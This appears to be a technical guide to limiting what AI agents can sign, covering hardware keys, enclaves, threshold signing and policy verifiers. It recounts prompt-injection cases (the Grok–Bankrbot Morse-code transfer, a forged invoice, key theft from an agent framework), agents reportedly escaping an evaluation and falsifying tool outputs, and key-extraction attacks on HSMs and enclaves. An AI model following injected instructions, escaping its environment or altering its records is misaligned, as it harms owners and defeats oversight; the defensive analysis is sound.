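# Limiting what an AI agent can sign: hardware-held keys, policy verifiers, allow-lists, rate caps, delays, logs and revocation

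## What an AI agent can do with a signing key

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software, for example to read messages, search the web, run commands or call payment services. Some agents can also use a cryptographic key to pay suppliers, publish software, certify documents or grant access in the name of a person or organisation. That person or organisation, the owner, sets the agent's limits and usually bears the loss when something goes wrong. Engineers limit such agents with hardware that holds the key, a separate program that checks each request before signing, lists of permitted destinations, caps on value, waiting periods, human approval, logs, and ways to cancel a key. Most of these controls are older than language models, and none depends on the agent behaving well.

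### Keys, signatures and relying parties

A digital signature rests on a pair of numbers. The private key is a large random number that its holder keeps secret. The public key is a second number, computed from the private one, which anybody may have. Computing the public key takes a fraction of a second, while nobody knows a way to get back from it to the private key in any practical amount of time on existing computers. Two procedures use the pair:

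- Sign(private key, message) → signature
- Verify(public key, message, signature) → valid or invalid

The signature is a short string of data that is valid for only one message. If someone changes a digit of the amount in a signed payment, verification fails, and nobody can make a new signature for the altered payment without the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that a person or program able to use the private key signed that exact message.

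The relying party is whoever verifies the signature and acts on the result, such as a bank, a blockchain or a software updater. It checks only the message, the signature and the public key, so the reason for signing has no effect on the result. A payment that a treasurer considered for a week, one made by mistake and one that a fraudster talked an agent into all verify in the same way. Signatures are useful because the check needs nothing else, so a stranger can do it in milliseconds without contacting anyone. A bank may also run its own fraud screening, but it can't learn from the signature why the payment was signed.

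Signing authority is the power to have a private key produce signatures that others will act on. An agent can have it without seeing the key, because a wallet service or signing device may sign whatever the agent sends. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) treats holding a private key and being able to sign with it as equivalent in effect, since either directly gives control over the assets. The paper compares this power to a bearer asset, which works for whoever has it, and contrasts it with the scoped and revocable credentials of ordinary web services.

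### What agents sign

An agent with signing authority can sign anything that its key is good for. Five kinds of message cover most of the practical cases.

| What the agent signs | Relying party | What follows from a valid signature | Can the owner undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment instruction | Bank or payment processor | Money leaves the owner's account | Sometimes, if the bank or the payee cooperates |
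| Blockchain transaction | The computers that maintain the ledger | Tokens move, or a program on the chain runs | No, unless the recipient sends the tokens back |
| Code commit (a recorded change to a program's source) | Code host and fellow developers | The change counts as the owner's work | Yes, though other people may already have copied or built it |
| Software release | The updater on each user's machine | The machine installs and runs the software | Only by shipping another release |
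| Document or certificate | Counterparty, authority or another program | The text counts as the owner's statement or commitment | By formal withdrawal or dispute |

Designers have done more to build specifically for agents in payments than in any other area. In x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started, an agent requests a paid resource from a web server, the server returns the status code "402 Payment Required" with machine-readable payment instructions, and the agent pays and repeats the request without any person taking part. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, adds sessions, in which the agent opens a channel backed by money in escrow and then signs a stream of small vouchers as it uses a service. In *SoK*, a survey of the security of such systems, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged the Machine Payments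 Protocol the most mature of the agent payment protocols in early 2026, with a live deployment. They described x402 as in early adoption and not yet standardised, and several rival designs as drafts or proposals.

The table's right-hand column matters as much as the others. A bad signature on a code commit is a nuisance if a colleague notices it the same afternoon. Blockchain protocols offer no way to reverse a final transaction, which is why the best-documented losses by agents so far have been in cryptocurrency.

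### A stolen key and a bad request

Signing authority can go wrong in two ways that need different defences. In the first, a thief obtains the private key and can sign anything from any computer, without the owner's software seeing the messages. The owner can only tell relying parties to stop accepting the key, and the warning may reach them too late. The usual protection is to keep the key in hardware that signs without releasing it, such as a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device built to hold and use keys.

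In the other case, the key stays in place, but the agent asks for a signature it should not have. Hardware doesn't prevent this, because an HSM signs any well-formed request from an authorised program, and the agent is that program. But unlike with a stolen key, the owner can check every signing request, which contains the exact data to be signed and names the key, before the key is used. Bad requests come from manipulation, error, or an agent pursuing its own aim.

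### Manipulation: Grok and Bankrbot

Prompt injection is text that someone places in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is processing as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. An invoice, a web page or a social media reply can carry an injection.

On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot, an automated account on the social network X that trades and sends cryptocurrency on plain-language instructions, reported a transfer of 3 billion DRB tokens to a stranger from a wallet assigned to Grok, xAI's chatbot. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes an explanation posted by Bankr, the company behind the bot. According to the post, every X account that interacts with Bankr automatically gets a wallet, whoever controls the account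 controls the wallet, and a prompt injection had led Grok to issue a transfer instruction.

The attacker first gave Grok's wallet a membership token, which switched on Bankr's full transfer functions for it. Then the attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok decoded it, and its public reply contained a plain English instruction addressed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's controller and executed it. The Morse code part is less certain than the rest, because the attacker had deleted the original post and CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse* reconstructed it from other people's posts.

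BeInCrypto puts the sum at $150,000 in its headline and about $174,000 in its text, CryptoSlate puts it at $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database lists a report that puts it at around $200,000. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds were returned. A group from the token's community replied that the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details. The remaining 20% stayed in dispute.

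Nobody stole a key. Bankr denies holding keys to the wallet, but BeInCrypto says Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer, so the public accounts leave it unclear where the key was held. Its location would not have changed the outcome.

Security engineers would call Bankrbot a confused deputy, which is a component with legitimate authority that someone else manipulates into using it for their purposes. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) took the idea from a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, since it recorded how much computing each customer used. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it. The lecture notes in UT Austin's *Confused Deputy* explain that the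 operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, so it allowed the write. The compiler had one authority from the user and another from the administrator, but the system had no way to match each action to the authority it should have used.

Bankrbot's check had the same gap. The instruction came from Grok's account, which controlled the wallet. But the check did not cover who had supplied the instruction's content, and that person had no right to the money. Hardy's compiler contained no language model, so prompt injection is only one way to confuse a deputy, though it is probably the easiest when the deputy is an agent that constantly reads text from strangers.

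### Error: Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026 an engineer gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000, which it was free to spend. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* identifies the engineer as Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and sent its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and giving it to people who begged in replies to its posts.

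The operator, pashpashpash, describes the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit. The software normally prompts the agent to save important facts to disk before it condenses a long conversation, but the crash skipped that step. In a new session, the agent reread its old transcripts and recovered its habits, but not the knowledge that its wallet already held about 52 million tokens. A stranger then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance, mistook the 52 million tokens there for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

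By the operator's estimate, that was worth roughly $450,000, some 1,500 times the intended gift. SolanaFloor puts the market value at about $441,000 but says the recipient reportedly got only around $40,000 when he sold within fifteen minutes, so the larger figures reflect a quoted price at which the whole lot could not have been sold. The operator at first suspected a prompt injection but concluded that it wasn't one. That seems right, even though a stranger's (possibly invented) story set off the transfer. The stranger asked for a small gift, which the agent was free to give to people with such stories, and the agent got the amount wrong on its own.

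In both incidents, outsiders expanded what the agent could do before anything went wrong. Someone gave Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked transfers, and gifts of tokens to Lobstar Wilde's wallet raised the amount at risk from $50,000 to nearly $500,000. An owner who sets limits based on today's balance does not account for such gifts.

### An agent with an aim of its own

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites the investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found agents researching ways to tamper with their own transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, agents altered what their tool calls returned. It is debatable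 whether these agents had an aim of their own or pursued an assigned one far past its limits. Either way, the practical consequence for an owner is, as Hua and colleagues conclude, that an agent's own account of what it did is not sufficient evidence. The same should hold for the reasons an agent gives when it asks for a signature.

A signing request looks the same whether the agent made a mistake, was manipulated or is working against its owner. It specifies a payee, an amount and a key, and a limit on any of these works even if no one knows why the agent made the request. The cause does affect how persistently the agent tries to get around a limit. An agent that has misread its balance will not split one large payment into twenty small ones to get under a threshold, but a manipulator might well instruct it to, and an agent working against its owner could think of it unprompted.

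### The reference monitor

The idea of putting a check between a program and the resources it uses goes back to a study for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its existing defences kept outsiders out, but the new threat was a malicious user who was authorised to log in. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. He set three requirements for it.

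- Every request passes through it. If some programs can go around the check, those programs have become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny.
- Nobody can tamper with it. Otherwise its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It is small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Without that, there is no way to know that it decides correctly in all cases.

Anderson applied these to a commercial system of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this protection lapsed whenever the operating system did work on the program's behalf, such as input and output. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times. Anderson also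 put little weight on tests that find no way in, since they leave the system's security unknown.

For a signing agent, the counterpart of the reference monitor is the policy verifier, a component separate from the agent that checks each signing request against the owner's rules before the key signs. The same requirements apply. If the agent also has a password for the bank's website, it can pay without the verifier, and if it can edit the file that holds the rules, it can remove any limit they set. A check inside the agent can be fragile. Bankr's developer said publicly that an earlier version of the bot had a hard-coded block on replies from Grok to prevent this kind of injection, and CryptoSlate reports that the block was lost when the agent was rewritten.

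Even a perfect reference monitor would not have protected the billing file at Tymshare, because the compiler was on the list of programs that could write to it. A verifier that checks only whether this agent may use this key has the same weakness, and would have approved both of the cryptocurrency transfers above. It also has to check what the message would do, including who gets paid and how much, and how much has already been paid out.

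### A purchasing agent and one payment

An invented example makes this concrete. A company runs a purchasing agent that can sign payments from an account holding $500,000. The company's rules are these:

- The verifier has payments of up to $2,000 to any of 40 known suppliers signed automatically, as long as these automatic payments total no more than $10,000 in any 24 hours.
- Larger payments, and payments to anyone new, fall outside that cap. They wait 24 hours, and the company can cancel them during the wait.

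Mao and colleagues sort financial agents into four levels of autonomy. A Level 1 agent carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. A Level 2 agent acts broadly within a policy, and people review its work from time to time. The purchasing agent falls between these two levels because its exceptions go through unless somebody objects.

Suppose the agent has made $6,200 of automatic payments in the past 24 hours, and a known supplier sends an invoice for $1,340.

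1. The agent reads the invoice and writes a signing request. It contains the paying account, the supplier's account, the amount and currency, the invoice number, a serial number that stops anyone from submitting the same payment twice, and the name of the key.
2. The verifier finds the supplier's account among the 40, finds that $1,340 is below $2,000, and adds: $6,200 + $1,340 = $7,540, which is below $10,000. It forwards exactly this data for signing.
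3. The key, inside a device that the agent cannot read, produces the signature.
4. The bank verifies the signature with the public key it has on file and moves $1,340.

Now suppose an attacker forged the invoice and hid a line of text in it to convince the agent that the supplier has changed banks. The agent believes it and asks to pay $1,340 to the new account. The amount is normal, but the account is not one of the 40, so the payment waits for 24 hours. If someone at the company notices and cancels it in that time, the company loses nothing. Otherwise the payment goes through, as would a request to send the full $500,000 to the same account, because the rules don't limit how much can be sent after the wait.

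A forged invoice can also list the supplier's real account and bill $1,900 for goods that nobody ordered. It passes every rule, so the bank pays at once.

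## Keeping the key where the agent cannot read it

A policy verifier can stop a payment only if the agent cannot sign without going through the verifier, so the agent must not be able to read the private key. An owner choosing where to keep a key has to consider both who can copy it and who can use it to sign.

| Where the key lives | Who can copy it | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File or environment variable | Any program with the agent's permissions, and anyone who can steer the agent | Anyone with a copy, from any computer |
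| Software vault | Programs that receive the key from the vault, and administrators of the machines involved | Anyone with a copy, and any program with a login to the vault |
| HSM or TPM | Nobody, if the settings are right and the interface has no flaw; also whoever holds a backup | Any program that can log in to the device |
| Enclave | The code inside it, and anyone who defeats the isolation | Any caller whose request passes the checks in that code |
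| Split between two machines | Only someone who takes both shares | Only the two machines together |

### Files, environment variables and vaults

Most agents that sign today use a key stored in a file, in the memory of a container (a walled-off environment for running one program), or in an environment variable (a named value that the operating system hands to a program). Sambrook and Sovio point out in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) that the tools an agent calls can usually read the same files as the agent. An injected instruction to read the key file and send its contents somewhere is enough to steal the key. They report that OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, lost private keys this way less than five minutes after an injection by email.

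A software vault is a server that stores secrets encrypted and releases them to programs that log in. It keeps keys off the disk and makes them easier to replace. But if the vault gives the raw key to the program that signs, anyone who can dump that program's memory can get the key. Some operators supply the key only at run time, to a container that is tightly restricted in what it can reach. That helps, but a program with administrator rights on the same machine can still read the key.

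Some vaults can sign on request instead of handing over the key. The agent never receives the key, but the vault's software still holds it in ordinary memory, where an administrator or an intruder on the vault server can copy it. For an agent with a few narrow tools and no access to that server, this is much safer than keeping the key in a file.

### Signing inside a hardware device

An HSM keeps the key out of ordinary memory. So does a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip built into many computers that protects keys for the machine it is in. Programs can use both through PKCS#11, a standard set of commands for cryptographic devices. The standards body OASIS published version 3.1 in 2023. In the purchasing example, signing the $1,340 payment with an HSM takes one setup step and four steps at run time.

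1. An administrator sends the command C_GenerateKeyPair. The device creates both keys from its own source of randomness and lets the public key out, for the bank to keep on file. The command also fixes the private key's settings. "Sensitive" means that the device will not reveal the key in plain form, and setting "extractable" to false means that the key cannot leave even in encrypted form.
2. The verifier opens a session and logs in with a PIN.
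3. It searches for the key by its label. The device returns a handle, a number that refers to the key during this session and contains nothing of the key itself.
4. The verifier sends C_SignInit with the handle and the choice of algorithm, then C_Sign with the data to sign, which here is the exact payment it has approved.
5. The device computes the signature inside itself and returns only that. For a common type of key it is 64 bytes long.

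If a program asks for the private key's value, the device returns an error. An early edition of the *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, which defines PKCS#11, states that a sensitive key always stays sensitive and that nobody can make an unextractable key extractable, so a program that takes over the session can't loosen these protective settings. But it also warns that if the owner doesn't choose these settings when generating the key, a rogue program may copy the key before the owner changes them.

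Copies of a key can also exist for ordinary reasons. Thales' *Application security*, a guide from a maker of HSMs, notes that owners often back up a key shortly after generating it and only then lock it into the device. After that, who can copy the key depends on where the backup is. A key imported from a file is worse, because nobody can show that the file had no other copies.

The login matters as much as the settings. In the steps above, the verifier has the PIN, and an agent that also had it could log in and skip the verifier. Sambrook and Sovio describe a less obvious version of this mistake. A developer can configure Git, the version-control program, to sign commits with a key in a hardware device. If an agent's verified signing route uses the same key, and the agent can run shell commands on the developer's machine, it can run "git commit" and get a signature without any checks. They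 recommend using separate keys for people and the agent, and keeping the direct Git configuration off machines the agent can reach.

Keeping the key in hardware does not determine which requests should be signed. In Sambrook and Sovio's tests, prompt-injected agents got hardware-held keys to sign the wrong files when no further checks were active.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

HSM makers commonly advertise certification under FIPS 140-3, a standard for cryptographic modules that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2019. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and US and Canadian authorities issue the certificates. A laboratory checks, among other things, that the module implements approved algorithms correctly, generates random numbers properly, tests itself at start-up, authenticates its operators and can erase its keys. It also examines physical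 protection, which has four levels. Level 1 requires little beyond production-grade parts, and Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering. Level 3 hardware must be hard to open and must erase its keys if someone opens a cover. Level 4 adds protection against attacks that use conditions such as extreme temperatures or voltages.

Software can get a Level 1 certificate, so "FIPS 140-3 certified" alone does not show that a key is in hardware. A buyer has to check the certificate for the level, exact model, firmware version and mode of operation. Thales tells its customers to run the device in its FIPS-compliant mode, because the owner can also configure it differently.

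The certification tests cover only the module itself. They don't cover who knows the PIN, how secure the server that holds the login is, or whether the supplier on an invoice exists. They also don't include a thorough search for sequences of permitted commands that together reveal a key, and such sequences have existed.

### How interfaces have leaked keys

Besides signing, PKCS#11 has commands for moving keys between devices. "Wrap" encrypts one key with another so that the result can leave safely. "Decrypt" turns encrypted data back into plain data. Suppose a device holds a payment key P, which may leave in encrypted form, and a second key W, which has permission both to wrap and to decrypt. An intruder who can send commands to the device needs two of them:

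1. Wrap P with W. The device returns P in encrypted form.
2. Decrypt that result with W. The device treats it as ordinary data and returns P in plain form.

Each command is legitimate by itself. Making P non-extractable blocks the first command, and giving no key both permissions blocks the second, provided the intruder can't change the permissions or create a new key that has both.

In *Attacking and fixing PKCS#11 security tokens* (2010), Bortolozzo, Centenaro, Focardi and Steel automated the search for such sequences. Their tool, Tookan, sends commands to a device and builds a model of its interface from the responses. A model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of commands, then looks for one that exposes a key, and Tookan tries it on the real device. The researchers extracted sensitive keys from various commercial tokens. Ca' Foscari University of Venice published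 a list of flaws with the tool, including some that can be exploited without a complex sequence of commands. On some tokens, a program could directly read keys marked sensitive or unextractable, which the standard forbids. On others, it could turn those markings off.

Those results concern particular tokens on sale around 2010, and they don't measure how common such flaws are in HSMs sold now. They show that marking a key "non-extractable" protects it only if the manufacturer has implemented the restriction correctly. They are also a reason to give the agent no access to the PKCS#11 interface, because an agent that can only submit payments to the verifier can't send a wrap command.

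### Putting the verifier and the key in one enclave

An HSM usually signs whatever an authorised caller sends, and the verifier runs on a server in front of it. Someone who takes over that server can remove the checks and keep signing. Some HSMs can run the owner's code inside the device. An enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer, designed so that the host's operator and other software cannot read its memory. It runs general-purpose code, so it can hold both the verifier and the key.

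A customer of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, can split off some of a virtual machine's processor cores and memory as a Nitro Enclave. The original machine is called the parent. The enclave has no disk, network connection or way to log in, and all its traffic goes through a local channel to the parent. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a guide from a security consultancy, advises designers to assume that an attacker controls the parent's operating system. Such an attacker can send the enclave any request, hold back its answers or shut it down, but should not be able to see the enclave's memory.

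Isolation alone doesn't show which code is running inside an enclave. An attacker who controls the parent could start an enclave with a verifier that approves everything, and the key must not reach that enclave. AWS deals with this in five steps.

1. **Measurement.** The developer builds the enclave's software into one image file, and the build tool computes a 48-byte fingerprint of it, the measurement. The AWS hardware and system software compute the fingerprint again when the enclave starts. Changing a $2,000 limit to $20,000 in the code produces a completely different measurement.
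2. **Attestation.** The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. The Nitro Security Module, a component that AWS provides for its enclaves, then signs a statement containing the measurement and the temporary public key.
3. **Comparison.** The owner has stored the payment key in encrypted form and has given AWS's key service a rule that only an enclave with the expected measurement may have it decrypted. The service verifies the attestation and compares the two values.
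4. **Release.** If they match, the service encrypts the payment key with the temporary public key and sends it through the parent, which sees only encrypted data. The enclave decrypts it.
5. **Use.** From then on the enclave checks each signing request against the owner's rules and signs those that pass.

The measurement identifies the code but does not show whether the code is correct, so someone still has to review the source for bugs and confirm that it produces the measurement in the rule. Because each update to the verifier changes the measurement, somebody also needs the power to edit the rule. That person, or an agent that obtains their AWS login, can authorise different code to receive the key.

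Several wallet companies use this arrangement for agents. Turnkey says in *Secure enclaves* that it runs key generation, signing and its policy engine in enclaves. MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025) proposes using two keys. The agent signs requests with an agent key, which only shows who is asking. A separate account key controls the money. Only the enclave uses the account key, and it first checks spending limits and permitted destinations.

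In the MetaMask design, the account key is stored in a database outside the enclave, encrypted with the agent key, and the agent's side can request this record through an export operation and decrypt it. The enclave applies its policy to export requests. But on the published description, an agent that has its own key and gets the database record by any other route could recover the account key without the enclave. An owner who wants the agent never to have the account key should disable export and encrypt the stored copy with a key that only the attested enclave can obtain. Because an enclave has no disk, it also loses its own record of how much it has already approved when it restarts.

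### Attacks through the memory slot

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on the enclave technology in Intel and AMD processors. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and carries the traffic between the processor and the memory.

| Attack | Products | Memory type | What the interposer does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Reads the encrypted traffic |
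| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Redirects protected addresses so that the attacker can replay or corrupt encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Reads the encrypted traffic |

SGX protects a single program's memory, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the two DDR4 attacks worked only on third-generation Xeon server processors, and the TEE.fail attack extended the WireTap method to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6.

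The equipment is cheap. KU Leuven, which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the device costs less than €50. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the WireTap interposer at less than $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) also kept their costs under $1,000 in *TEE.fail*, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, and sellers of enclave-based services had argued that the supposed expense would keep anyone from trying.

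All three attacks exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted result until the key changes. An observer can't decrypt the traffic but can recognise when a value comes back. *TEE.fail* turns this into a way to steal signing keys. The common signature method ECDSA uses a fresh secret number *k* for every signature, and the software processes *k* a few bits at a time, each time fetching an entry from a table in memory. The researchers recorded what every entry looked like in encrypted form. They then watched which entries the processor fetched and so recovered *k*. The rest is school algebra. With *n* a public constant, *z* the hash of the message, *d* the private key and (*r*, *s*) the signature,

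s = (z + r·d) / k (mod n), so d = (s·k − z) / r (mod n).

Everything on the right-hand side is public except *k*. Observing one signing operation was enough to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated fully trusted and up to date.

With such a key, the researchers could use any computer to sign attestations for code that was not running in an enclave. This defeats the comparison step in an arrangement like the one above, because a key service that accepts the attestation would release the payment key to an impostor. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's Confidential Computing checks for graphics processors by presenting an attestation from a different machine. They extracted signing keys directly from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newer Zen 5 processors, without needing the attestation key.

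The attacker must install the interposer and, for TEE.fail, also control the machine's operating system. A prompt injection can't install hardware, but the machine's operator, its technicians and anyone else with time alone in the server room can. This is a serious problem for blockchain networks that let strangers join with their own hardware based on an attestation, and a smaller one for a company that rents from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's physical security.

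Neither chipmaker promised a fix. Intel said that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues cite Intel as saying that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in existing processors. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a repair needs new hardware, and machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack. Some operators have begun to accept attestations only from processors they know are in secure locations.

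These researchers did not attack AWS Nitro. Its attestations come from AWS's own system, so an attacker could not forge one with an Intel attestation key. Neither fact proves that Nitro resists physical attacks, and its customers still rely on AWS to control access to the machines.

Some attacks do not require physical access. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older server line. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and read out the secret seed from which the chip's attestation keys are derived. An owner who relies on attestation needs to follow such findings and be able to stop accepting a processor type at short notice.

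### Splitting the key between two machines

Threshold signing avoids keeping the whole key in one place. Several machines each hold a share of the key, and a set number of them must cooperate to sign. Algithami describes it as one way cryptocurrency custodians have tried to avoid a single point of theft. For an agent, the simplest arrangement is 2-of-2, with one share on the agent's side and the other with the policy verifier.

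For example, suppose private keys are numbers from 0 to 100 and addition wraps around at 101. The agent's side holds 37 and the verifier holds 88. These shares add up to 125, which wraps around to 24, the private key. Someone who steals the 37 learns nothing about the key, because each of the 101 possible keys matches some value of the verifier's share. Real keys have about 10^77 possible values.

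The two sides can sign without ever adding their shares. In the Schnorr signature method, *G* is a fixed public value, and anyone can multiply it by a secret number while nobody can practically undo the multiplication. Call the shares *x₁* and *x₂*. The public key is *X = x₁·G + x₂·G*. To sign a payment *m*:

1. The agent's side picks a fresh random number *k₁* and the verifier picks *k₂*. They exchange *k₁·G* and *k₂·G* and add them to get *R*.
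2. Both compute *e*, a hash of *R*, *X* and *m*.
3. The verifier checks *m* against the owner's rules. If the payment breaks a rule, the verifier stops, and no signature comes about.
4. Otherwise the agent's side computes *s₁ = k₁ + e·x₁* and the verifier computes *s₂ = k₂ + e·x₂*.
5. The signature is *R* together with *s = s₁ + s₂*.

The relying party checks that *s·G = R + e·X*, as it would for an ordinary signature, and can't tell that two machines took part. Protocols used in practice add steps, for instance to prevent one side from choosing its random number after seeing the other's contribution. ECDSA, which many blockchains use, needs a more complicated exchange because its formula divides by *k*, so the two sides can't simply add their parts.

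The extra messages slow signing. MetaMask says signing takes 4 to 5 seconds when five machines hold shares, and cites this as a reason to prefer an enclave. The figure comes from a vendor explaining its choice of product, and a two-machine arrangement should be faster. A delay of a few seconds doesn't matter when an agent pays a supplier's invoice, but it would matter if the agent paid for each web request.

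When the key is split between the agent and a verifier, an attacker who tricks the agent into giving away its share can't use it without the verifier's. An intruder in the verifier can't make payments alone either, whereas an intruder in a server with a login to an HSM can. If either side suspects theft, the two can refresh the shares by adding a random number to one and subtracting it from the other. The key stays the same, but the stolen share no longer works with the other side's new share.

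These benefits depend on the two machines being under separate control. If both belong to one cloud account, its administrator can take both shares. The two sides should also generate their shares separately, because a program that creates the whole key and then splits it could keep a copy. With 2-of-2, losing either share means losing the key, which for a cryptocurrency wallet usually means losing the money. To avoid this, owners can create three shares, any two of which can sign, and keep the third offline. But the third share and the agent's can then sign without the verifier, so the third has to be kept somewhere the agent can't reach.

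### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular website. Browsers around the world relied on them. After an intruder obtained false certificates in the summer of 2011, the security company Fox-IT investigated. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gives Fox-IT's findings.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a network-attached HSM, in a physically secured room and on a part of the network with no direct internet connection. A key could sign only after someone had activated it with a smartcard. An intruder broke into the company's public web servers on 17 June, worked through the office network and reached the certificate servers on 1 July. The intruder first tried to create false certificates on 2 July, first succeeded on 10 July, and eventually controlled all eight servers that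 managed certificates.

Those servers were authorised callers, so the intruder could use the keys without copying them. The keys could sign only after staff had activated them with smartcards. DigiNotar had no records of when staff had used the cards, though one had reportedly been in a vault the whole time. But logs on some of the servers showed that the software had automatically produced revocation lists, the signed lists of cancelled certificates that an issuer publishes at regular intervals. Signing these lists required an active key, so at least some of the keys had been left on and available to the intruder, apparently to let a routine job run unattended. An owner whose agent has to sign at any hour will be tempted to leave its key active in the same way.

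Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates and did not consider its list complete. One of them, for Google's domains, was used to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar had detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew of and believed the matter contained. The Google certificate was not among them, and it became public only on 28 August.

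Investigators could not use the HSM to find out what else the intruder had signed. The relevant logs were on servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering. The software might also have produced false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Because there was no reliable way to tell them apart, the rules of the certificate system required revoking every certificate that the compromised authorities had issued, including those of customers who had done nothing wrong.

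## How a policy verifier checks a request before signing

DigiNotar's HSM signed for the intruder because the requests came from servers that had permission to send them. A policy verifier also checks what each request would do. The reliability of its decision depends on how accurately it interprets the request, how well it tracks earlier requests and how well it is isolated from the program that sends them.

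### From request to signature

The verifier in the purchasing example works in seven steps.

1. Authenticate the caller. The agent signs each request with a key of its own, which identifies it but cannot move money. Turnkey (2025), whose wallet service works this way, has the caller sign the whole request, including the time, and rejects requests more than an hour old. A time limit alone would let someone resend a captured request within that hour, so the purchasing agent's requests also carry a serial number.
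2. Parse the exact bytes to be signed, which means splitting the raw message into fields such as payee, amount and currency.
3. Derive the effect, meaning what the signature would do to the owner's money.
4. Load the rules and the stored state. Here the state is the list of payments signed in the past 24 hours and the serial numbers already used. The agent must not be able to write to either.
5. Evaluate the rules, starting from "refuse" and changing the verdict only if a rule permits the payment.
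6. Record the decision and add the amount to the running total.
7. Send the same bytes to the key and release the signature.

In pseudocode:

```
handle(request):
    caller = authenticate(request)        or refuse
    bytes  = private copy of request.bytes
    effect = derive(parse(bytes))         or refuse

    with no other request in progress:
        rules, state = load()
        verdict = REFUSE
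        if a rule permits (caller, effect, state):
            verdict = SIGN or WAIT, as the rule states
        record(bytes, verdict)
        if verdict is SIGN: add effect.amount to state
        save state

    if verdict is SIGN: return key.sign(bytes)
    return verdict
```

The rule for automatic payments permits the $1,340 invoice from the earlier example. The verifier saves the new daily total of $7,540 before it asks for the signature. If the machine crashes between those two steps, the company loses $1,340 of its allowance for the day. If the verifier asked for the signature first, a crash could leave a signed payment out of the total.

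By evening the total stands at $9,100, and another known supplier sends an invoice for $1,250. Paying it would bring the total to $10,350, which is over the daily cap, so the rule for automatic payments doesn't permit it. The waiting rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only payments above $2,000 and payments to anyone new. The verdict therefore stays at the default, "refuse", and the supplier gets paid a day late. The company probably didn't think of this case. If the default were to sign, the agent could keep paying known suppliers $1,900 at a time, even past the daily cap.

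The line "with no other request in progress" is needed because simultaneous requests can each pass the check but together exceed the limit. If the total is $9,100 and the agent sends two $800 requests at the same moment, each passes because it would raise the total to only $9,900, but together they raise it to $10,700.

### Reading the bytes

The verifier has to base its decision on fields it parses itself from the bytes to be signed, not on the agent's summary of them. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could send a summary reading "$1,340 to a known supplier" with bytes that pay $480,000 to a stranger. The summary would pass every rule, but the bank would act on the bytes. The verifier can still show the summary to a person or keep it in a log.

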